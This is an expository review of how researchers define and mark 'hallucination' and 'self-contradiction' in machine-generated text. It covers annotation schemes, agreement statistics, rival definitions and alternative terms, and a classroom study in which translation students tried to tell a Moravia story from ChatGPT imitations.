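# Hallucination and self-contradiction as labels for errors in generated text

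## How do people mark errors in generated text?

To assess text written by a computer program, researchers often ask readers to mark each error and label it. Two of these labels are "hallucination" and "self-contradiction". A self-contradiction is a pair of statements in one text that cannot both be true, and few researchers dispute this definition. A hallucination is, very roughly, something the program made up. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition, so a passage that counts as a hallucination under one definition may not count under another.

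Machine-generated text is the output of language models. A language model begins as a statistical model of a very large collection of writing. It assigns a probability to any string of words and generates text by choosing probable words one after another. Spelling, grammar and tone follow patterns that recur throughout the collection, so the output is nearly always fluent. Individual facts often follow no pattern. For example, neither a person nor a program can work out a stranger's birthday from their name, but a sentence with the wrong date is as well formed as one with the right date.

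Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training collection appear there exactly once, a model that has had only this first round of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests undermine this by encouraging guesses. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three dates are hallucinations in the paper's sense of plausible falsehoods.

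That was in May 2025, and the common errors change quickly. Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reported a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever cited works that do not exist, a well-known fault of earlier models. But chatbots still make confident mistakes. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact still sees "a confidence problem" in them.

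### Spans, labels and references

An evaluator is anyone or anything that reads a text and judges it, such as a crowd worker, a translator, a student or, quite often now, another language model. In many studies, evaluators give the text a mark out of ten, but a single mark does not show where the errors are. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more detailed procedure named Scarecrow. The models it tested are now old, but the procedure is still a good example of how evaluators mark errors.

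Evaluators read one sentence from a news article and a paragraph that continues it, without knowing whether the paragraph comes from a model or from the original article. When they find a problem, they highlight the smallest stretch of words that contains it, which can be a single word. This stretch is called a span. They label each span with exactly one of ten error types, rate how bad the problem is from one to three, and explain it in their own words.

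Five of the ten labels concern language: faulty grammar, straying from the opening sentence, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence. Three concern facts: bad arithmetic, statements the evaluator knows to be false, and violations of common sense. The other two, Needs Google and Technical Jargon, cover what Dou and colleagues call reader issues, which are passages that the evaluator cannot assess without outside help and that may be correct. Hallucination is not one of the labels. An evaluator who marks a self-contradiction also highlights the earlier statement that the span contradicts.

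Marking errors takes time and money. Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course that ended in a test with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. They then paid $3.50 for each paragraph, and ten workers reviewed each one. The workers marked about 41,000 spans in some 1,300 paragraphs.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in its general form. The evaluator receives a text, a list of labels, guidelines and, if there is one, a source. The evaluator then returns a list of marks, each with a start point, an end point, a label and sometimes a reason. A reference is whatever the evaluator checks the text against, and the source is one kind of reference. In one of the paper's tasks, language models had summarised weather data, phone specifications and football results, and the evaluators had the data in front of them. A short story has no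 such source, but an evaluator can check it against facts about the world, the prompt (the instructions that the program received) if it is available, or the story's own earlier sentences.

Kasner and colleagues also had language models mark errors. Marking a thousand texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model. Overall, the models agreed only moderately with the human evaluators. Whether this reflects poorly on the models depends on how good the human marks were, which takes some arithmetic to estimate.

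### Scoring the evaluators

Suppose a text of 100 sentences has ten errors, each in a different sentence. An evaluator marks eight sentences, six of which contain errors. The other two marks are false positives, meaning that those sentences contain no error. Precision is the share of marks that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of errors that the evaluator found, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.

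An evaluator can have high recall but low precision, or the reverse. In a text of 100 sentences, 10 of which contain errors, an evaluator who marks every sentence has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Marking a single obvious error and stopping gives a precision of 100% but a recall of only 10%. If the text has no errors, even one mark results in a precision of zero.

Now let a second evaluator read the same text and mark eight sentences too, five of which the first evaluator also marked. The pair treat 94 of the 100 sentences alike, since they both mark five and both leave 89 alone. That looks impressive until one works out what chance would do. Two people who each marked eight sentences at random would treat about 85 sentences alike, simply because most sentences go unmarked. Measures of agreement therefore take chance out:

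(0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.59

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing where the real errors are, so two evaluators can agree very well and both be wrong.

In practice, there is no list of the real errors to check people's marks against, so Dou and colleagues compared each evaluator with the nine others who had read the same paragraph. One person's recall ranged from 2% to 35%, depending on the label, and precision from 17% to 88%. They used ten evaluators because their pilot studies had led them to conclude that most marks identified real problems but that any one person missed many. The low precision figures, such as the 17% for common-sense errors, don't necessarily contradict this. They probably understate how accurate the marks were, because if everyone misses most errors, a mark that nobody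 else made may well be a real error that the other nine overlooked.

Evaluators' chance-corrected agreement on bad arithmetic was nearly perfect, at 0.99, but almost all of that agreement came from words that no one had marked. A second evaluator marked only 30% of the words that at least one had marked as bad arithmetic.

Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 error marks made by crowd workers, all of whom had passed a qualifying test that only about one in five candidates passed. They judged 49 of the marks (45%) correct and 31 wrong. Another 17 had the wrong label, which in the similar cases they describe meant that the worker had found a real problem but misnamed it. The other 11 were partly right or impossible to decide. The researchers also found the task hard. When they marked a dozen texts themselves, their average agreement was 0.44 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall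 into one figure, treating one person's marks as the answer key for another's. The evaluator in the invented example, with 75% and 60%, would score 0.67.

### Quality and authorship

Finding errors in a text and judging whether a machine wrote it are separate tasks, though studies often give both to the same readers or treat error marks as clues to the author. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that a choice between "real" and "fake" can confuse the two, since a machine's paraphrase of a true news story is both machine-made and true. Their 1,054 participants used one sliding scale for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. Ratings on neither scale separated human from machine text, but the comparison rests on very few human-written items, because about 98% were machine-made, and the models that produced them are now old. Accuracy rose over the first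 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake", a pattern that matters to anyone planning to hire evaluators.

How well people can tell machine-generated text from human writing depends greatly on the reader and the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) collects earlier results, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-presentations and were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, people reached about 55% after training. Yet people who use language models for their own writing every day identified machine-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that revealed it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports a similar spread, from 49.9% for trainee teachers reading student essays to 97% and 99% for raters of personal statements in physical therapy.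 Some people can therefore tell, but an untrained evaluator's guess is usually weak evidence.

Grammar errors are useful for judging a text's quality but can mislead readers about who wrote it. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Michael Farrell (2026) asked 69 translators which of three Italian stories were written by a machine. One was by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two were by ChatGPT. Translators who wrongly attributed Moravia's story to a machine complained of its grammar mistakes, while some who wrongly attributed a ChatGPT story to a human praised its correct grammar. Dou and colleagues found that error counts can also fail to distinguish human from machine writing. After they changed the settings that control how GPT-3, the strongest model they tested, picks its next word, evaluators marked about as few errors in its paragraphs as in the journalists'.

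The question readers are asked also changes what they notice. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), Farrell gave the same three stories to twenty volunteers at a public library and asked only how much they had enjoyed them. ChatGPT's stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42 out of ten and Moravia's 6.83, a small difference in a small group. No reader mentioned the grammar mistakes that earlier participants had picked out when trying to identify machine-written text. Farrell thinks the task may explain this, but also that translators and library visitors probably read differently. The safest design is to ask about the text and its author separately and compare the answers, as *LLM or Human?* (2026) did with readers of research summaries.

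### The two labels

Evaluators need different information to recognize a hallucination and a self-contradiction. To see that 15 June is the wrong birthday for Kalai, a reader has to know the right one or look it up. Farrell gives an example of self-contradiction from one of the ChatGPT stories, in which a man hesitates at a front door before knocking, and in the next sentence the doorbell rings. He could have both knocked and rung, but nothing in the story suggests it, and a reader needs only those two sentences to see that something is wrong.

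In 2025 Farrell advised researchers to avoid the word hallucination and to ask evaluators to look for self-contradiction instead. He based this advice on one classroom experiment with Italian short stories. He judged that every hallucination students reported in the machine-generated stories could equally be called a self-contradiction.

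## What does "hallucination" mean, and would another word be clearer?

Whether Farrell was right to treat his students' hallucinations as self-contradictions depends on what "hallucination" means, and people have used the word for very different things. According to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), it described a useful technique in computer vision around 2000, in which programs sharpened blurry pictures by adding plausible detail that the camera had not recorded. Researchers in machine translation later used it for an error in which a fluent translation had nothing to do with the original sentence. Others then applied it to summaries, chatbots' answers and mistakes by programs that operate web pages. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for papers published up to October 2023 and collected 333 definitions. They found no agreed definition, and some conflicted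 with each other.

Much of the disagreement is about what evaluators should check a claim against. A claim may fail if an evaluator checks it against an article but pass if she checks it against an encyclopedia.

### Sources and facts

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they regard as the standard definition. They distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In one of their examples, a news report dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but a program's summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same report mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine without naming a country, so a summary's statement that China has started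 trials is an extrinsic hallucination.

The claim about China may well be true. Ji and colleagues accept that some extrinsic hallucinations are correct, and even useful because they supply background the source lacks. Most researchers are still wary of them because they can't be checked against the source. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes, for instance, probably wants it to contain only what is in the notes.

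The source depends on the task. For a summary it is the original article, and for an automatic weather report it is a table of measurements. For a conversation it is the earlier turns, a page of background knowledge, or both. The source can therefore include the program's own replies, and a program that contradicts one of them is being unfaithful to its source.

When a user asks a question, there is no source text. In 2022 Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this case, and most of the work they reviewed treated knowledge of the world as the source, which stretches the meaning of "source" a long way. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. But as chatbots spread, many people came to use hallucination for any fluent statement that is false. This sense covers Kalai and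 colleagues' "plausible falsehoods" and most everyday use of the word.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes both meanings under "hallucination" and adds a third. In its scheme, a hallucination conflicts with the user's input, with something the model has already written, or with established knowledge about the world. These are usually called input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting hallucinations. A context-conflicting hallucination is a self-contradiction, so in this scheme Farrell's preferred label names one kind of hallucination instead of replacing the term.

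The three kinds overlap, which causes trouble when evaluators must choose one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used a language model to sort hallucinations into these categories, allowing it to answer only A, B or C. Suppose a user mentions her two sons, and the program first writes about two sons and later about three sons. The later sentence conflicts with the input, with the context and, if she was telling the truth, with the facts, so any of the three letters would be correct.

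### Training data

Some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 survey came to think that the word was being used too broadly. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating hallucination from factual error altogether. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, whether or not it is factually correct.

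They illustrate this with two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a user asks in December 2024 where the most recent Summer Games took place, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

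Their argument for the split is practical. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it will not gain any knowledge. Letting a model look things up will help it get more facts right. If developers measure both problems with one number, they can't tell which one they have reduced.

The drawback is that an evaluator can rarely inspect a model's training data, which may run to trillions of words and which companies seldom publish. Bang and colleagues get round this in two ways. Two of their three new tests use questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume nearly every advanced model has trained on. The third asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The right response is to admit ignorance, and a description of the shop's unique collection of novels counts as a hallucination. The Wikipedia tests look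 much like tests of factual accuracy, but their questions cover material the model has probably trained on, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to gaps in the training data.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same split but has difficulty classifying other popular sets of factual questions, such as SimpleQA. Calling a wrong answer on SimpleQA a hallucination in this sense would require evidence that the model could have learned the right answer in training, which researchers generally don't have.

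Bang and colleagues kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but changed the boundary between them. Extrinsic now means inconsistent with the training data. A claim that the input neither supports nor contradicts can now be intrinsic, although in 2022 it was the standard example of an extrinsic hallucination. The change also affects which outputs count as hallucinations. Ji and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a model reproduced someone's phone number from its training data, because the number was not in the source. Under the later definition, a real phone number recalled from the training data is consistent with that data, so it is not a hallucination when given in answer to a plain question. Three researchers, Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung, worked on both papers.

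### Confidence

All of these definitions compare a claim with something else. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition about how the model words the claim. It defines a hallucination as a confident error, where "confident" means only that the answer expresses no doubt. If the date is wrong, "His birthday is 15 June" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, but maybe 15 June" is not, because it warns the reader to check.

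They then divide confident errors by whether rewording the question can get the right answer. If it can, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know it was Noah. If no rewording works, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and they call the error a confabulation.

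Kim and colleagues tested the scheme by asking two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions, each in up to 30 different wordings. They also varied the instructions and the settings that control how a model picks its words. About ten rewordings were enough to give fairly stable labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions the models got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% fell under expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added one instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations dropped to 4% and expressed uncertainty, which the scheme does not count as hallucination, rose to 32%.

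This matters for automatic hallucination detection. Seven detection methods that rely on signs of uncertainty gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to questions in the uncertain group, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. These gaps are modest compared with the differences between methods, but they suggest that a detector can score well partly by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

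Oddly, though, the scheme labels questions rather than individual answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong date when first asked, never gets it right under any rewording, and once, when invited to, says that it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues' rules classify the question as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though the first user saw a confident falsehood. Conversely, if the model first says that it doesn't know but gives the right answer after a rewording, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination. This may not matter much for research into which repairs work on which errors. But an evaluator with a finished story can't ask the question again, so she can use only the scheme's condition that the error must be confident. That condition excludes very little in a story, because narrators rarely express doubt about what happens next.

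### A definition with blanks to fill in

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the competing definitions into one. In its opening example, a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general questions might not, because it is true.

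Liu and colleagues' answer is that both people have left something out. Before calling anything a hallucination, a researcher should fill in three blanks:

- W, the reference world model, is a description of what counts as true for the task. It could be an article, a database, the real world or the position on a chessboard.
- V, the view, is the part of that world which the model can see.
- P, the conflict policy, settles which source wins when two of them disagree.

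With these in place, an evaluator splits the text into separate claims. Each claim c, made in response to an input x, is true, false or unknown. The text contains a hallucination if and only if, for at least one claim,

T(x, c) = false

where T is the rule that assigns the verdicts, given W and P. In the Holmes case, the reply is a hallucination if the passage overrides the real world and is not one if the real world overrides the passage.

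An advantage of this scheme is that it forces people to state what they are checking against. If a computer can store the whole reference world, it can do the checking without a human evaluator. In chess, for example, a program can use the board and the rules to test a model's claim that White can capture the queen in one move. The scheme also separates hallucinations from other mistakes. A program that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page with no such button has hallucinated. If it reads the page correctly but then picks a poor next step, it has made a planning error.

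The unified definition doesn't quite cover all the older ones, however, because it counts only claims that are false, not those that are unknown. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million. The retrieved document has no population figure, so this claim is unknown and doesn't make the answer a hallucination, although other claims in the same answer do. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, call a claim on which the source has no information an extrinsic hallucination. To count such a claim under the unified definition, a researcher would need a further rule that whatever the source omits is false.

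Liu and colleagues also explain hallucination as "inaccurate world modeling", meaning that the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They distinguish cases in which a model may represent its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident anyway. But the formal test uses only the text, so a confident wrong birthday counts as a false claim whatever happened inside the model. They also accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could hallucinate through overconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. This doesn't matter much to an evaluator, who can't see the internal picture and doesn't need it to apply the formal test.

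### One sentence under six definitions

A hypothetical clock museum stopped opening on Sundays last month, but every mention of its hours in a model's training data includes Sunday. A user gives the model a newspaper article about the museum's history that doesn't mention its opening hours, and asks for a summary. The summary includes the sentence "The museum is open on Sundays." Another user asks the model about the museum's hours without providing an article and gets the same sentence in reply.

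| Definition of hallucination | The sentence in the summary | The sentence in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the source | Extrinsic hallucination | No source to check, or an intrinsic hallucination if knowledge of the world stands in for one |
| False about the world | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| In conflict with input, context or fact | Fact-conflicting hallucination | Fact-conflicting hallucination |
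| Inconsistent with input or training data | Intrinsic hallucination, because the article does not support it | Not a hallucination |
| Confidently wrong | Hallucination | Hallucination, and a confabulation if no rewording gets a better answer |
| False in the stated reference world | Not a hallucination if the article is the reference, a hallucination if the world is | Hallucination if the reference is the museum as it is today |

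The sentence contains the same error in both places, but its classification ranges from "not a hallucination" to three or four different kinds of hallucination. The classifications differ most for the reply in the right-hand column. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because the model repeated what it had learned. Kim and colleagues name out-of-date training data as a typical cause of confabulation, so for them it is a good example of the more persistent kind of hallucination.

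If the museum started opening on Sundays again, the sentence would become true. Evaluators who check it against the world would then no longer mark it, but those who check it against the article still would. The sentence is not a self-contradiction under any of the six definitions, unless the same summary also says the museum is closed at weekends.

These differences in definition make headline figures hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean for a technique to reduce hallucinations by 40%. Under the summary definition, it might mean that the program adds fewer outside facts, including true ones. Under the training-data definition, a program could improve a great deal and still give outdated information, such as last year's opening hours.

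### How careful are researchers about the word?

The variety of definitions would do little harm if everyone stated which one they were using. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) checked whether people do by examining 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which human readers had judged hallucinations, nearly half of them in summaries.

They say the definitions differ in three ways. The first is the reference a passage is checked against, which they call the grounding criterion. The second is the standard of proof, which is whether a passage counts as hallucination only if the reference contradicts it or also if the reference fails to support it. The third is how many types of hallucination the evaluators have to tell apart.

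Five of the 64 evaluations gave no definition. In 11 cases, Schmidtová and colleagues could not work out what the evaluators had checked the text against. In the rest, the source was by far the most common reference, and only seven used outside knowledge. The standard of proof was generally vague, and some definitions were so loose that two careful people could easily apply them differently. One scoring guide gave a zero only to texts with "no stuff that is not factual" and a one "even if there is one stuff that is not correct".

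Clear instructions can make up for a weak definition, but they were often missing too. Only six of the 64 evaluations included examples for the evaluators. For 27, the researchers published no measure of agreement between evaluators, and only two reported low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers with poor agreement left the figure out. They picked the papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often, so these papers are unlikely to be the field's most careless.

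Kim and colleagues examined a different set of 91 papers, all from five leading conferences and with "hallucination" in the title. About 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the first authors, a small sample. Twenty-three thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported making that distinction in their own work. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the share of papers that define the word had fallen steadily since 2021. This may be because writers assume that readers already know what it means.

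### Where careful definitions fail

Even a precise definition can put quite different errors under one label. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, shows this with a program that turns data into sentences. The data describe a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices. He considers several sentences that the program might produce, including these three:

- "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant"
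- "x is a veggie restaurant"
- "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant"

Dušek and Kasner's scheme has two labels. A sentence contains a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the data, and an omission if the data don't follow from it. The sentences about the veggie restaurant and the affordable Norwegian restaurant each get both labels. But the Norwegian sentence contradicts the data, while the veggie sentence could be true, since an Italian restaurant can be vegetarian. Ji and colleagues' scheme separates these two sentences, but it labels both vegetarian sentences extrinsic hallucinations, even though one leaves out the price and cuisine and the other includes them.

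Van Deemter's repair is to ask about logical consequence in both directions. Writing ⊨ for "has as a consequence", there are four main cases:

- If input ⊨ output and output ⊨ input, the two match.
- If input ⊨ output but not the reverse, the output is too weak. "x is an Italian restaurant" leaves out the price.
- If output ⊨ input but not the reverse, the output is too strong. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds something.
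- If neither follows from the other, the evaluator also asks whether they contradict each other, like the Norwegian sentence, or are merely independent, like "x is a veggie restaurant".

This system classes self-contradictory outputs as too strong, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the input. The sentence "x is a veggie steak restaurant" is an example, if one reads it as a contradiction. Van Deemter gives self-contradiction its own type within this class. He also points out that when a program writes an essay or answers an open question, there is often no input for the text to match, though an evaluator can still check it for self-contradiction. This supports Farrell's advice, at least for texts without a source.

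Van Deemter discusses the limits of this logic. Taken literally, a weather report that promises "wall-to-wall sunshine" doesn't follow from any table of temperatures, so evaluators have to understand the metaphor before they apply the test. Some additions are also too vague to be worth marking. In a pilot study of advertisements, his team encouraged evaluators to ignore claims like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because an unhappy customer would find it hard to prove them false in court.

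Some sentences mislead without being false. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives an example from a program that writes basketball reports: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Most readers will assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he scored his 15 points for the other team. Reiter would count as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. Van Deemter also wants evaluators to consider what a sentence implies as well as what it states.

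That rule catches errors that matter to readers, but it also makes the verdict depend on the reader. Someone who knows basketball might not be misled about Thomas. In an example from Reiter, a report credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Some evaluators marked this as a hallucination and others didn't, because they disagreed about whether the word covers three players or two. There may also be no fact that settles whether a tourist attraction 10 kilometres away is "close".

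Self-contradictions can be easier to spot. In one medical summary that Reiter describes, the patient has no family history of bowel problems and also has a father with a history of colon cancer. A reader who has never seen the consultation can tell that something is wrong, though not which statement to correct. Moramarco and colleagues, who studied such summaries, counted contradictions of this kind as hallucinations and also recorded how serious each error was. Wrongly reporting that a patient has been vomiting could change his treatment, while the same mistake about his wife probably wouldn't, though each adds one to a count of hallucinations.

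### Would another word help?

Another reason many people would like to replace the word is that a language model doesn't perceive anything. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and colleagues raised this objection in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. A person who hallucinates has a sensory experience with no external cause, but a language model has no senses, and its errors come from its data and prompts. Østergaard and colleagues also think the metaphor is stigmatizing because it links a software fault to a symptom of mental illness, and to schizophrenia in particular.

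Ji and colleagues defend the comparison. They argue that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise seems grounded in something real and is hard to spot at first glance. This describes the text fairly, but the comparison is odd because the text seems real to the reader, who is not the one said to be hallucinating. The defence also doesn't address the complaint about stigma.

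**Confabulation** is probably the most popular substitute. In medicine it describes people, often with brain damage, who fill gaps in their memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. The term doesn't imply perception, and it fits the invented birthdays well. But Maleki and colleagues point out that it is also associated with mental health conditions, so it raises the same worry about stigma. Kim and colleagues object that the clinical term is too narrow to cover everything people call hallucination, because it concerns missing memories. They use it only for errors that no rewording can fix.

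The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses confabulation as the general term in its guidance on the risks of generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. RiskTemplate (2026), a website about risk management, quotes the definition as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The guidance also includes outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, and those that "contradict previously generated statements in the same context", so NIST counts self-contradiction as confabulation. Kim and colleagues would not normally count a contradiction between two sentences of a story, because they define confabulation as a confident error about a fact that the model can't produce however one asks. Writers therefore disagree about what confabulation covers, as they do about hallucination. Others treat the two words as synonyms. The full title of *Confabulations from ACL Publications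 (CAP)* (2025), for example, calls it a dataset for detecting scientific hallucinations.

Some researchers favor **fabrication**. About 40% of respondents preferred it in a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, and Maleki and colleagues like "fact fabrication" because it covers many of the usual cases without the medical associations. The word fits the Storyhouse bookshop example very well. It fits less well when a summary turns a company's disappointing results into good ones, because the program has distorted a fact instead of inventing one. In ordinary English, fabrication also suggests a deliberate lie. The word is a bigger problem for Farrell's purposes because a short story is entirely fabricated, so a student asked to mark the fabrications in a story by Moravia could reasonably mark all of it.

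The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater chose a different word for the title of their 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. In the philosophical sense, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, **bullshit** is talk produced without concern for whether it is true. The word's advantage is that it emphasizes how the text was produced. A model picks probable words in the same way whether the resulting sentence is right or wrong, so no special malfunction causes the wrong ones. But that makes the word useless as a label for errors. By that definition, the correct sentences are bullshit too, so an evaluator has no reason to highlight one span over another.

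**Guess** is plainer and isn't insulting. It fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that encourage guessing, and DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for the same man look like guesses. But a guess can be right, so the word doesn't identify an error. If one of the three dates had been correct, it would still have been a guess. Some errors also don't look like guesses, because the program had the right answer in its input. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a program summarized an article about a company that had missed analysts' expectations, and wrote that the company had exceeded them.

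Liu and colleagues would keep "hallucination" because they think it is too well established to ban or replace. Kim and colleagues also keep it, as the cover term for their two kinds of error. Keeping it seems sensible for general conversation, where people mostly want a word for "the program made something up". The complaint about stigma is still a good reason for a writer to choose another word, though it gives no reason to expect that the new word would lead to better error marks.

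Evaluators need to know what to check. Two people can follow the instruction "Mark every claim that the article does not support" in much the same way, and it makes the sentence about the museum's Sunday hours an error. "Mark every claim that is false today, and look up anything you are unsure of" is also clear, and neither instruction contains the word hallucination. If a researcher asks only for confabulations or fabrications, the evaluator still has to decide whether to open the article, search the web or reread the previous page. A short story has no source article, and for most of its sentences there is nothing to look up.

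## What happened when readers marked errors in human and machine stories?

*Can postgraduate translation students identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2025) mainly tested whether people with some training in linguistics could recognize machine-generated Italian. The students had to mark hallucinations in short stories, with no source article to compare them with and no internet. The advice about the word "hallucination" was a by-product of the study and takes up two short paragraphs.

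### The classroom experiment

The participants were 23 postgraduate translation students at IULM University in Milan. They had two 30-minute lessons, a week apart, on language models and the faults that people had reported in their writing. Eleven labels came out of this:

- excessive repetition of words or phrases
- redundancy, which means repeating information without adding anything
- non-existent words
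- blandness
- verbosity
- low burstiness, which means that sentences vary little in length and structure
- lack of complex analysis
- grammar and spelling mistakes
- hallucination
- self-contradiction
- unnecessary technical jargon

The lessons drew partly on Scarecrow, whose evaluators had read English news articles, and partly on an earlier study that Farrell (2025) summarizes in *Synthetic-text editing*. In that study, two Italian speakers used GPT-4 to write English articles about art education, and professional editors then improved the drafts. Neither study examined fiction or Italian text, so it was unclear how well the labels would suit an Italian short story.

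The human-written story was Moravia's *L'incosciente* ("The Reckless Man"), from a collection published in 1954. To get machine-generated stories with a similar plot, Farrell uploaded it to ChatGPT-4o and asked what prompt would have produced it. The suggested prompt described a young person who, under the influence of a romantic interest, writes a threatening letter to the owner of a villa, grows more and more afraid, and tries to get the letter back. Farrell entered this prompt into a new chat to produce the first story and altered it for five more. For one of these, he told the model to avoid the usual faults of machine-generated text, such as repetition and uniform sentences. For the other four, he asked for the style of an Italian writer: Moravia himself, Elena Ferrante, Giorgio Faletti or Oriana Fallaci.

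Farrell cut each story into four consecutive parts and distributed the parts among four sets. Each set held seven excerpts of roughly 270 to 470 words, one by Moravia and six by ChatGPT, in random order. The students knew only that each set contained at least one human and one machine excerpt. They scored every excerpt from 0 (human) to 10 (machine), with 5 for uncertain, and reported which faults had influenced them. Giving examples was optional because time was short. The students couldn't consult each other, and they couldn't go online because a quick search might have turned up Moravia's text.

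Anyone who finished early went on to the next set. The students made 178 assessments in total, counting each student's judgement of one excerpt as one assessment. Moravia's excerpts received 27 and ChatGPT's received 151.

Cutting up the stories made self-contradictions harder to find. A student who read one set saw only a quarter of each story and could not have noticed, for example, that a character had a brother in the first part and was an only child in the last. Farrell thought longer excerpts would probably help.

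### Two students out of 23

On average, the students couldn't tell Moravia's story from ChatGPT's six. Moravia's scored 5.22, close to "uncertain", and ChatGPT's ranged from 3.00 to 5.85, where lower scores meant a story seemed more human. Four of ChatGPT's stories seemed more human than his. The story rated most human, at 3.00, came from a prompt that listed faults to avoid. One of Moravia's four excerpts averaged 7.14, the third-highest score among the 28. The automatic detector Plagramme did far better, giving Moravia's story a 17% probability of being machine-generated and ChatGPT's between 73% and 94%.

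Two students also did much better than the rest. Student No. 8 gave both of the Moravia excerpts she read a 0 and gave ChatGPT's six between 5 and 10. She said the key was very short, simple sentences that served no stylistic purpose. Over the previous year she had often used ChatGPT and similar tools to reword and summarize texts, which fits the finding in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that daily users are good at recognizing machine-generated non-fiction. Student No. 20 gave Moravia's excerpt a 3 and ChatGPT's excerpts 7 to 9. She noted that his was the only text to mention specific places in a consistent way, though she may have meant something looser than an absence of self-contradiction.

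Could they have been lucky? Farrell imagines a student who guesses without reading. She first guesses how many of the seven excerpts are human-written, from one to six, and then guesses which. Her chance of getting both right is

1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42

With 23 such students, the probability that at least two succeed is about 10%. Farrell takes this as strong evidence of skill, which seems generous, since researchers usually want a figure below 5% and his depends heavily on the factor of 1/6. If all the students had assumed that exactly one excerpt was human-written, each would have had a 1 in 7 chance, and two or more would have succeeded by luck about 86% of the time. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out Student No. 8's second excerpt and her complete confidence about both, so she probably wasn't guessing.

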